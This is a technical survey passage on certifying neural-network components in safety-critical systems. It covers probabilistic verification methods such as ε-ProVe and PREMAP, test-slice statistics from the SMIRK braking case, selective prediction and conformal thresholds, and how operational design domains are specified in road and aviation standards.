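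Exact counting quickly becomes too slow, so the same researchers designed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples failing inputs and splits the space at their median, which should leave about half of the failures on each side. It keeps one side at random and continues splitting until the remaining part is small enough to count exactly. It then doubles the count once for each split to estimate the total for the whole space, and reduces that estimate by a safety factor. It repeats this process several times and keeps the smallest result, which gives a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with a stated probability. This bound can justify rejecting a network but not accepting one. For acceptance, developers would have to count the inputs that meet the requirement instead.

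A count does not show where the good inputs are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ε-ProVe, an algorithm that returns a list of safe boxes, each defined by a range for every input. It works like the interval example but uses random samples instead of bounds. The algorithm draws 3,500 points from a box and runs the network on them. It accepts the box if every output meets the requirement, marks it unsafe if every output fails, and splits it if the results are mixed. It leaves out any box that is still mixed at the smallest permitted size.

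In the earlier example, sampling would have accepted [1.5, 1.875] immediately, where interval bounds were inconclusive. But it might also have accepted an interval that ran slightly past 2, if no sample fell in the part beyond 2. The guarantee limits how large such an unsafe part can be. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that *n* independent samples all missed the unsafe part would be less than 0.995ⁿ, which is about one in 40 million for 3,500 samples. The researchers chose 3,500 so that, with 99.9% confidence, the 0.5% limit would hold simultaneously in up to 10,000 boxes.

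Each of these boxes may contain a few failing inputs, so the boxes are not a strict under-approximation. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned for one small network and found failing inputs in two of them. These inputs made up less than 0.05% of each of the two boxes. That would be acceptable only for a requirement that tolerates rare errors.

In return, ε-ProVe is fast. For one network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1% of the input space was safe. ε-ProVe found boxes covering 78.5% of the space in 0.4 seconds. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it covered 64.7% in a minute, compared with a sampling estimate of about 67.6%. Across all benchmarks, its coverage was on average 1.27% below the reference figure.

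Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum share of the safe region that their method will find, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs *d* grows. Let ε be the smallest side length that the search allows. If the safe region divides into boxes whose sides are all at least *k* times ε, the method finds at least ((*k* − 2)/*k*)ᵈ of the region. For *k* = 10 this is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and less than 1% with 22. The theorem also requires εᵈ to be larger than the share of unsafe points permitted in a box. With the 0.5% used in the experiments and five inputs scaled to 0–1, ε must be above 0.34, so *k* can be at most 2 and the guaranteed share is zero. The theorem therefore does not explain the high coverage measured in the ACAS Xu experiments, which was about 98% of the safe region for one of the networks.

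### Preimage approximation

Zhang and colleagues still require strict proof but replace interval bounds with linear ones. In the small example, one halving splits [0, 3] into [0, 1.5] and [1.5, 3]. On [0, 1.5], relu(*x* − 1) never rises above the straight line *x*/3, which joins its values at the two ends. So *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − 2*x*/3 = *x*/3, which is never negative, and the whole interval is safe. On [1.5, 3] the second neuron is always on, so *f*(*x*) is exactly 2 − *x*, which is at least 0 up to *x* = 2. Linear bounds therefore give the exact region [0, 2] after one halving, while interval bounds proved only [0, 1.5] after three rounds. Linear bounds do better because they preserve the dependence of both neurons on the same *x*.

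For a larger network the bounds take the form

**A**_L *x* + **b**_L ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ **A**_U *x* + **b**_U

on a given part of the input space. If the requirement is *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, the inputs for which the lower bound is at least 0 form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, in which every point is good. The inputs for which the upper bound is at least 0 form an over-approximation. PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds up the region in a loop:

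1. It computes a polytope for each part of the input space.
2. It uses random samples to estimate how much of the true region each polytope misses.
3. It splits the part with the largest gap, either by cutting the range of one input or by separating the inputs that turn a chosen neuron on from those that turn it off.
4. It adjusts the free slopes in the linear bounds to make the new polytopes as large as possible.

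The loop stops when coverage, the share of the true region that the polytopes fill, reaches a target. Developers can also stop it earlier and keep a smaller region that is still valid. Sampling only guides the search and measures the coverage, so a bad sample cannot put a failing input inside a polytope.

On a parking task with two inputs, an exact method needed about 53 minutes and 13 polytopes on average to describe the region. PREMAP covered 94.5% of it with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. The table compares this result with those for harder tasks and for ε-ProVe. The digit networks classify 784-pixel images, and they must classify one particular image correctly even if every pixel changes by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1.

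| Method and task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Share of region found | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-ProVe, small test network | 2 | 2 × 32 | 99% | 335 | 0.4 s |
| ε-ProVe, ACAS Xu network 2.1 | 5 | 6, 300 neurons in all | 98% | 2,462 | 27 s |
| ε-ProVe, robot navigation | 22 | 2 × 64 | 96% | 545 | 61 s |
| PREMAP, parking | 2 | 2 × 10 | 95% | 4 | 1.1 s |
| PREMAP, pole balancing | 4 | 2 × 64 | 76% | 66 | 31 s |
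| PREMAP, digits, change of 0.07 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 76% | 40 | 29 s |
| PREMAP, digits, change of 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 75% | 563 | 366 s |

Comparing the shares does not show which method is better, because PREMAP stopped at a preset target (90% for parking and 75% for the other tasks) and its pieces contain no failing inputs.

PREMAP can also succeed where a yes-or-no verifier gives no answer. For a digit image with changes of up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that, by a sampling estimate, filled the whole region. In a pole-balancing task, the verifier correctly answered that the requirement did not hold everywhere, while PREMAP returned 95% of the region where it held.

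Zhang and colleagues compare PREMAP with INVPROP, an earlier method that originally computed only over-approximations. INVPROP uses the output requirement to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. On the parking task, INVPROP gave a slightly tighter over-approximation than PREMAP in less time. On larger control networks, the repeated tightening took a lot of computation. In one aircraft-formation task, INVPROP had found 44% of the region after six minutes, while PREMAP found 76% in 13 seconds.

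Difficulty can rise abruptly as the number of inputs grows. PREMAP was run on digit images in which the pixels of a small central square could take any value. It needed one polytope for a 3 by 3 square, but with a 4 by 4 square it had reached 43% coverage after 678 polytopes and more than eight minutes.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These networks are hard to analyse because they have so many neurons, with 28,800 in the first layer alone of the paper's traffic-sign classifier. PREMAP2 chooses which neuron to split by how loose each neuron's linear bounds are, and uses samples to settle some parts of the space before doing any computationally intensive optimisation.

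The researchers tested PREMAP2 on traffic-sign photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in which a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels could take any colours. They aimed to cover, within ten minutes, at least 90% of the patterns that leave the sign correctly classified. PREMAP2 achieved this for 70% of the patches on a convolutional network and 85% on a fully connected one, compared with 36% and 50% for the original PREMAP.

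### Limits of cost and of the requirement

Halving the range of each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about four million for the 22 inputs of the navigation network. For the 3,072 colour values of a traffic-sign photograph, the number of boxes has 925 digits. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth with the number of inputs, but the number of combinations can double with every neuron that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The successes on images therefore involve either a few pixels that change freely or many that change slightly.

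The requirement must also be a condition that a computer can evaluate from the inputs and outputs. PREMAP needs a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, such as "the score for a stop sign is higher than every other score". This is the right requirement only if every image in the region shows a stop sign. That assumption is reasonable for a patch on a photograph that people have already labelled, since even the largest patches covered less than 4% of the image. Nobody can state the right requirement for all possible images, just as nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

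Gopinath and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that every point in a cluster has the same true label as the cluster's examples. They expect this to hold deep inside a cluster, but acknowledge that the edges may lie where examples are sparse and true labels differ. If the assumption fails, the algorithm can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout part of a region where that answer is wrong.

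If a requirement limits the failure rate, the proof must also account for how often inputs occur in operation. Suppose the network is proved not to fail anywhere in a region *U*, and *p* is the probability distribution of inputs in operation. The failure rate is then at most 1 − *p*(*U*), because failures can occur only outside *U*. When the inputs are images, the volume of *U* is a poor estimate of *p*(*U*), since nearly all of the input space is noise. A region could fill 90% of the volume and still exclude most realistic images.

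Björklund and colleagues let the user attach a weight to each input. For a dark photograph, they gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than any in the picture, because a real sticker would be in the same poor light. They did not exclude these patches, because someone could use a reflector or a lamp. They also compute confidence intervals for the coverage, which were less than one percentage point wide in most tasks with the default of 2,000 samples. The estimates are less precise when the weights make most samples count for almost nothing. In a test on income prediction, the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the actual number of samples, and the estimates varied between runs.

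### From proved inputs to describable conditions

The runway detector's operational design domain is defined in nautical miles and degrees, but its inputs are pixels. A pilot can check that the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway, but can't use a list of 563 polytopes in 784-dimensional space, even if every point in them is safe. The polytopes also cover only small changes to one image, while "within 3 nautical miles in clear daylight" covers every image the camera could take under those conditions. To support a claim about that domain, the proved set would have to contain all those images.

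The gap is much smaller when the inputs are physical quantities. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so each box from ε-ProVe is a condition that an engineer can read. There may still be too many boxes to list in a manual. Developers can choose a few simple ranges that lie inside the proved boxes, which shortens the description but leaves out the rest of the proved region. The regions found by clustering are harder to describe, because each limits the sum of five differences rather than each quantity separately.

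A computer can check inputs without a readable description of the proved regions. The guards that Păsăreanu and colleagues propose could test whether an input satisfies the inequalities of some proved region, which takes only simple arithmetic. This would protect the system during operation, but an airline deciding whether to use the detector at a particular airport would still not know how often the guard would reject images there.

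Researchers can translate the description of some conditions into pixel values. Björklund and colleagues modelled a sunbeam falling across a stop sign. Since a beam only adds light, they let each pixel in a triangular area range from its original colour to white. This set contains every beam that fits in the triangle, at any brightness, and many patterns that no beam would produce. PREMAP2 could approximate the safe part of the set, though only for one photograph and one triangle.

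A broader translation would need a function *g* that turns operating conditions *s*, such as distance, angle and time of day, into images. The conforming region would then be a set of conditions,

{*s* : *R*(*g*(*s*), *f*(*g*(*s*))) holds},

and its dimension would be the number of conditions instead of the number of pixels. But *g* would have to reproduce everything in a real image that affects the network, including dirt on the lens and vehicles on the runway. Otherwise the proof would apply only to simulated pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest replacing some of the proofs about components with testing or simulation where formal analysis does not scale, and accept that the guarantees for those components are then only empirical.

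## Estimating the conforming region from test data

When developers cannot prove how a network behaves on every image its camera could take, they can run it on a sample of labelled images and count the failures. This supports a weaker claim than a proof does, that the failure rate over a domain is below some limit with a stated confidence, provided the sample resembles the images the system will receive in operation. To estimate the conforming region, developers divide the domain into parts and keep those where the failure rate is low enough.

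### Dividing the test data into slices

A slice is a subset of the test data that shares a describable property, such as pictures of children or pictures taken in rain. Developers use slices as follows:

1. They choose attributes that could affect performance, such as distance and weather.
2. They label every test image with these attributes and group the images accordingly.
3. They count the failures in each slice and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate.
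4. They keep the slices whose bound meets the requirement and exclude the others from the claimed domain.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a safety case that includes slices of this kind. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network uses a camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network filters out images that differ from the training data, so the car does not brake for a cone or a box. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately simple, consisting of a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

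One requirement is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were three figures the model had never seen: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The rates below are the published number of misses divided by the number of images containing a pedestrian.

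| Slice | Pedestrian images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |
| Male | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Female | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

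The detector easily meets the 7% limit within 50 m, with or without the filter. But it misses 16% of the pedestrians who touch the edge of the image, usually as they enter or leave the camera's view. Without the filter, the detector missed 165 pedestrians at the edge and 165 within 50 m, so these may be largely the same images, which are too few to affect the average much. Borg and colleagues record the problem in a log of known errors, describe it as expected, and conclude that the system meets all its requirements. The problem may matter little if the pedestrian soon moves fully into view. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path, the system always braked at the first opportunity, and the car avoided all but two collisions.

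When we add distance as a second attribute, we find that the poor overall result for children comes mostly from children outside the ODD. With the filter on, 4,035 of the 4,329 missed children were more than 80 m away, beyond the ODD's limit. Within 80 m, the system missed 294 of 50,696 children, or 0.6%.

The filter increased the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600 but hardly changed the number of missed women. But the only man in these images is the construction worker. The filter may have rejected him because of his work clothes, and the slice cannot show whether it would also reject a man in a suit.

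### How many tests a slice needs

As with ε-ProVe's random samples, a detector that fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs in a slice has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* independent tests. For *p* = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. So if developers plan and run about 3,000 such tests and see no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% describes the procedure, which would pass a slice with a failure rate of 0.1% or more at most one time in 20.

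A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests for the same claim, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300. Developers have to choose the plan before testing. If they add tests whenever there are too many failures, the 5% risk no longer holds.

With 20 slices, any of the 20 bounds could be wrong, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. Each slice then needs about 6,000 tests without a failure, or 120,000 in all, for all 20 bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

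Such a strict test also rejects good detectors. A detector that fails on 0.01% of inputs, a tenth of the limit, has a 55% chance of passing 6,000 tests without a failure. If it were that good in all 20 slices, developers would still lose about nine of them on average, and the region they kept would be much smaller than the true conforming region.

To plan a test that good detectors usually pass, developers can use a formula from Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. If *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the failure rate that developers expect, the number of tests should be at least

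(*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)².

Here *z*₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good system and *z*₂ on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Both are 1.645 if each risk is 5%. For a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.05%, the formula gives about 31,500 tests. The same detector would pass the 3,000-test plan, which allows no failures, only 22% of the time.

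All of these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. The SMIRK images are not, because they are frames from simulated video, taken ten times a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Each pedestrian figure appears in 616 scenarios, with about 110 pedestrian images per scenario. If we count each scenario as one test, even no failures in 616 scenarios would only support a failure rate below about 0.5%. That bound would also require a random sample of scenarios, but Borg and colleagues chose theirs from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances.

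### Searching for weak slices

Engineers cannot examine every combination of attributes by hand, and most image collections have no labels for attributes such as clothing or occlusion. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates parts of this work. It starts with a list of attributes from the ODD and labels each object using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A search algorithm called SliceLine then ranks combinations of attributes by their errors and the number of objects they cover.

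CLIP makes mistakes, and these can make a weak slice look stronger. Suppose a detector misses 10% of partly hidden pedestrians and 1% of fully visible ones. If 20% of the pedestrians labelled "hidden" are really visible, and 5% of those labelled "visible" are really hidden, the measured miss rates will be 8.2% and 1.45%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate for hidden pedestrians as

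(*e*_h × *q*_v − *e*_v × (1 − *q*_h)) / (*q*_h + *q*_v − 1),

where *e*_h and *e*_v are the measured miss rates for the two labels, and *q*_h and *q*_v are the proportions of each label that are correct. In the example this gives (8.2% × 0.95 − 1.45% × 0.2) / 0.75 = 10%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. They derive extra terms to correct for the dependence, but estimating those terms takes a lot of human work.

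A list of attributes can also miss failures that depend on how objects relate to each other. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A second model scores how well each object fits the condition, and the method keeps the condition if errors increase with the score. On a benchmark of human-labelled failures, this raised Precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked results that are correct, from 0.63 to 0.73. The method does not give a bound on the failure rate under the conditions it keeps.

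*CB-SLICE* (2026) explains errors through the concepts a model has learned. It separates cases where the model gets a concept wrong from cases where every concept is right but the combination is rare. *HiBug2* (2025) also predicts weak slices that have not yet appeared in the data, which can help developers choose what images to collect next.

Developers can use these methods to decide what to exclude, but a safety claim is about the slices that remain. If a search finds no weakness, the detector may perform well everywhere, or the search may have lacked the attribute that would reveal one.

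In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) search for difficult test images instead of weak slices. Adding such images lowered measured performance in their case studies on stop signs and railway tracks. They treat this as a success because it reveals weaknesses. But a test set built this way will usually contain a larger share of difficult images than the system would meet in operation, so the failure rate on it is a poor estimate of the rate in service.

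### Choosing the domain after seeing the results

Developers who search through many slices will also find some that look good by luck. Ten attributes with three values each define 3,240 slices that fix three attributes, such as "child, far away, in rain". Suppose the highest acceptable miss rate is 1% and a detector's true miss rate is 2% in every slice. With 8,100 independent test pedestrians spread evenly, each slice contains 300. On average, seven or eight slices will contain no misses. For a single slice chosen in advance, 300 tests without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the developers claim conformance for the seven or eight slices without misses, every claim is false because the true miss rate in those slices is still 2%.

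The ordinary bound fails here because the developers used the same results to choose the slices and to judge them. This can also happen less obviously. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an expert using its tool to search for cars in snow, then moving a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. This is a sensible way to investigate a weakness, but if developers then exclude the slice, results on the remaining test data will look better partly because the expert drew the boundary around known failures.

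The simplest remedy is to test the chosen domain on fresh data, which must stay unused until the domain is final. If the domain fails and the developers redraw it, they need another fresh set.

The developers can also correct for every slice they considered, including those they rejected. For the 3,240 slices, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of tests needed from about 300 to about 1,100 per slice. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the developers may keep any slices they like. The increase is modest because the required number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of slices. The developers must list the slices before they see the results, so they can't use this correction for a boundary drawn with a slider.

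A third method is to test a series of domains in a fixed order. Developers might first test a detector with the sun at least 40° above the horizon, then at least 30°, then at least 20°, and stop at the first domain that fails. Each test can use the full 5% risk, because they make a false claim only if the first non-conforming domain in the series passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

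### Using the model's own confidence

A domain can also consist of the inputs on which the model is confident. Most classifiers produce a score *c*(*x*) with each answer, and developers can accept only answers whose score reaches a threshold θ. The claimed domain is then

*D*_θ = {*x* : *c*(*x*) ≥ θ}.

This is called selective prediction. The proportion of inputs that the model accepts is its coverage, and the error rate among those inputs is its selective risk. For example, if 7,000 of 10,000 images reach the threshold and the model gets 14 of them wrong, its coverage is 70% and its measured selective risk is 0.2%. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and usually reduces the risk.

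Choosing the threshold from test results creates the same selection problem as choosing slices. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) addressed this with a procedure that many later methods build on. The user sets a maximum risk and a permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sorts the labelled examples by confidence and tries the middle score as a threshold. It calculates an upper bound on the risk, then tries a stricter threshold if the bound is too high or a looser one if it is acceptable. With 10,000 examples, this search takes about 14 steps. The algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps, as a Bonferroni correction would. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model answered for almost 60% of the images with a guaranteed error rate of 2%, at 99.9% confidence. An answer counted as correct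 if the true label was among the model's first five guesses.

Conformal methods set thresholds by a different argument, based on ranks. Suppose developers have *n* labelled calibration examples and the system then receives one more input. If all *n* + 1 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new input is equally likely to have any rank among them. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), extends this argument to many kinds of error. For selective prediction, we can count the calibration examples that a model accepts and gets wrong. If this number is *k*, the developers choose the lowest threshold for which

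(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error rate. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, up to nine accepted errors are allowed.

This guarantee limits the chance that the model will accept the next input and answer it wrongly. If that limit is 1% and the model accepts only half of its inputs, the error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) could be 2%. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, so the threshold computed from one particular set could exceed the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure instead bounds the selective risk of the threshold it returns, with a stated confidence.

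Both approaches need calibration data that represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Independent examples from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but images collected in summer are not exchangeable with images from the following winter. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to changes in how often each kind of input occurs. The adapted method gives more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that are more common in the new conditions. Developers can use it only if they know, or can estimate, how these frequencies have changed.

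### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

If the mixture of conditions in a test is unrealistic, testers can correct the overall rate by weighting each condition's result by how often that condition occurs in operation. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% in a test with nine cats for every dog, and 86% with the proportions reversed. Weighting either set of results by the real proportions in Germany, about four cats for every three dogs, gives 90.7%.

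An ODD for a car or train has far more conditions, and they depend on each other. Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistic model of the ODD. An engineer lists the things that can occur and divides their properties into classes, such as strong, moderate, weak and calm wind. The engineer then states how often each class occurs and describes the dependencies, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm uses this information to compute the probability of every combination of classes. Testers can draw test cases according to these probabilities or reweight existing results.

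The dependencies can change the answer considerably. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 30% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Treating the two as independent gives 3%. If a detector misses half of the pedestrians when it is both rainy and dark, those conditions could add 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

Reweighting cannot supply results for a combination of conditions that nobody tested, and the estimate remains uncertain if a common condition has few test images. It also works only if the test images within each class are typical of that class. Wiesbrock therefore advises dividing classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but acknowledges that doing so systematically is hardly possible. For a collection like Sahu and Carlan's, correcting the proportion of rainy images would not be enough if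 the developers had picked the hardest rainy images they could find.

Even with perfect weights, the result is only an average. Wiesbrock considers a system that may miss a person on the railway tracks in at most 10⁻⁸ of cases. If it misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸. The system roughly meets the overall target but misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit separately to each group and using the probabilistic model to weight the other conditions within it.

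Rare conditions can hide much larger failures. If one pedestrian in 2,000 stands at the mouth of a particular kind of tunnel, a detector could miss all such pedestrians and raise its overall miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points. A random test with 3,000 pedestrians has a 22% chance of including none of them. The same people also face the danger repeatedly, since someone who lives near such a tunnel may cross there every day.

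### From a system target to an error rate per image

The limit on the failure rate has so far been taken as given. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. In the safety analysis, failure of this warning counts as minor and may occur at most once per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how smaller failures combine into a larger one, divides this allowance among the system's parts. After adjustments for flight length and the number of signs, the machine-learning component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

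The component has time to examine 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has an independent miss probability *p*, the chance of this is

Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* = 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Because the component combines 12 images, a target of one failure in 5,000 operations becomes a limit of one miss in ten images.

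Pai also calculates how many test images are needed to establish this rate. He wants the measured rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. A general inequality that assumes nothing about the distribution of the images gives 26,393 independent samples. He notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could require fewer.

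The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, from steadily shorter distances. If the network always missed either all 12 or none, a miss rate of 10% per image would mean failure in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but uses the assumption to set the requirements. He says that engineers must verify those requirements, including the original target, with realistic sequences. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a failure.

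A rare condition can make the component miss its target even if the network's average miss rate per image is well within its limit. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in most conditions but 60% when the sun is low behind the sign, which happens on 1% of approaches. Its average miss rate is 5.55%, below the 10% limit. But when the sun is low, the chance of at least seven misses in 12 images is about 67%, even if the misses are otherwise independent. The component therefore fails on about 0.67% of all approaches, 33 times the permitted rate. Separate testing in low sun would reveal the problem, and the developers would then have to improve the network or exclude those approaches from its domain.

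## Describing the limits as an operational design domain

Developers who want to exclude taxiing towards a low sun must define it, for instance as "the sun is less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the camera's line of sight". Test engineers need this definition to choose images, assessors to compare the claim with the evidence, and pilots to know when the warning may fail. An operational design domain (ODD) describes such limits using conditions that people can name and instruments can often measure.

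### The definition and the road taxonomies

SAE's standard J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include, among others, limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. ASAM, an automotive standards association, quotes this definition from the 2021 edition and adds that a feature can have only one ODD. For example, a motorway feature that works in fair weather by day and by night has a single ODD that covers both day and night.

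The phrase "designed to function" expresses an intention. Developers who include rain in the ODD commit to making the system work in rain, but only proof or testing can show whether it does.

In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of attributes from which developers can build an ODD. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, uses the taxonomy and adds a format for writing the ODD down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this structure for aircraft and describes its three top-level groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, atmosphere and the connection to outside infrastructure. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Each group is divided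 into finer attributes. For example, weather includes rain, which is specified in millimetres per hour.

A short ODD in this style, for a car that relies on the daytime pedestrian detector, might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Group | Attribute | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | city street or rural road | permitted |
| Scenery | Tunnel | any | excluded |
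| Environment | Sun | at least 5° above the horizon | permitted |
| Environment | Rain | up to 2 mm per hour | permitted |
| Environment | Fog | visibility below 200 m | excluded |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | cars, cyclists, pedestrians | permitted |
| Dynamic elements | Car's own speed | up to 50 km/h | permitted |
| Dynamic elements | Car's own speed | at most 30 km/h if it is raining | conditional |

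At 40 km/h, the car is inside this ODD on a dry road and leaves it when rain begins. The table doesn't list snow, so readers need a rule for unlisted attributes. ASAM distinguishes a restrictive mode, which excludes anything unlisted from the ODD, from a permissive mode, which includes it. The car could therefore drive in snow only under the permissive mode. That mode can produce absurd results, and ASAM gives the example of a permissive ODD with no entry for lane width, which would accept a lane 1.5 m wide that an ordinary car can hardly use. In the tabular format that Werner and colleagues adopt, developers assume that unlisted attributes do not affect the system, and must then check that assumption.

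ASAM also wants every situation to be clearly inside or outside the domain, which rules out undefined terms such as "heavy rain". One of its examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with drops larger than 1 mm. This definition may not suit a particular camera, but two engineers with the same measurements will agree on whether it applies.

ASAM developed OpenODD so that computers could read such descriptions too. An engineer could then search a library of test scenarios for those inside an ODD, or compare two versions of an ODD to find what changed. University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* describes another aim, to help manufacturers and authorities establish whether a vehicle may drive in a given authority's area. ASAM released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). At an ASAM seminar in 2026, a Volkswagen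 engineering manager described how the company's self-driving affiliate, MOIA America, applies OpenODD, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

### Operational domains in aviation

Road and aviation engineers use the abbreviation "OD" differently. ASAM uses "operational domain" for the real-world conditions a car encounters, which may not match the ODD. The European aviation regulator EASA uses it for the conditions in which the whole aircraft system should work, which a road engineer would call the system's ODD. EASA uses "ODD" only for the machine-learning constituent.

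EASA asks developers to trace the constituent's parameters to those of the OD, but Werner and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on how to do this. They propose the same kind of table at both levels, with two extra columns for the constituent. One records how often each value occurs, because evidence about how well a model generalises holds only for data distributed like the data it came from. The other records which sensor supplies the value, though some attributes have no sensor. For example, a camera system may not measure the weather separately, but the weather still belongs in the ODD because developers need images taken in each kind of weather.

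*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides the parameters differently. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude. System health parameters specify which failures the component must tolerate, such as a broken sensor or a damaged control surface. The road taxonomies have no top-level group for health, even though a network designed for two cameras may fail if one breaks.

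Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their approach with a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Engineers assign the takeoff part of the envelope to a machine-learning constituent, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They have too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet. The constituent must still handle those takeoffs, for instance by passing them to a function without machine learning. In other designs, the model's ODD could equal the OD, or extend beyond it to leave a margin.

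Kaakai and colleagues sort data by their relation to the ODD. The examples below apply to the takeoff model.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
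| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level |
| Inlier | outside the ODD, but moved inside by a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
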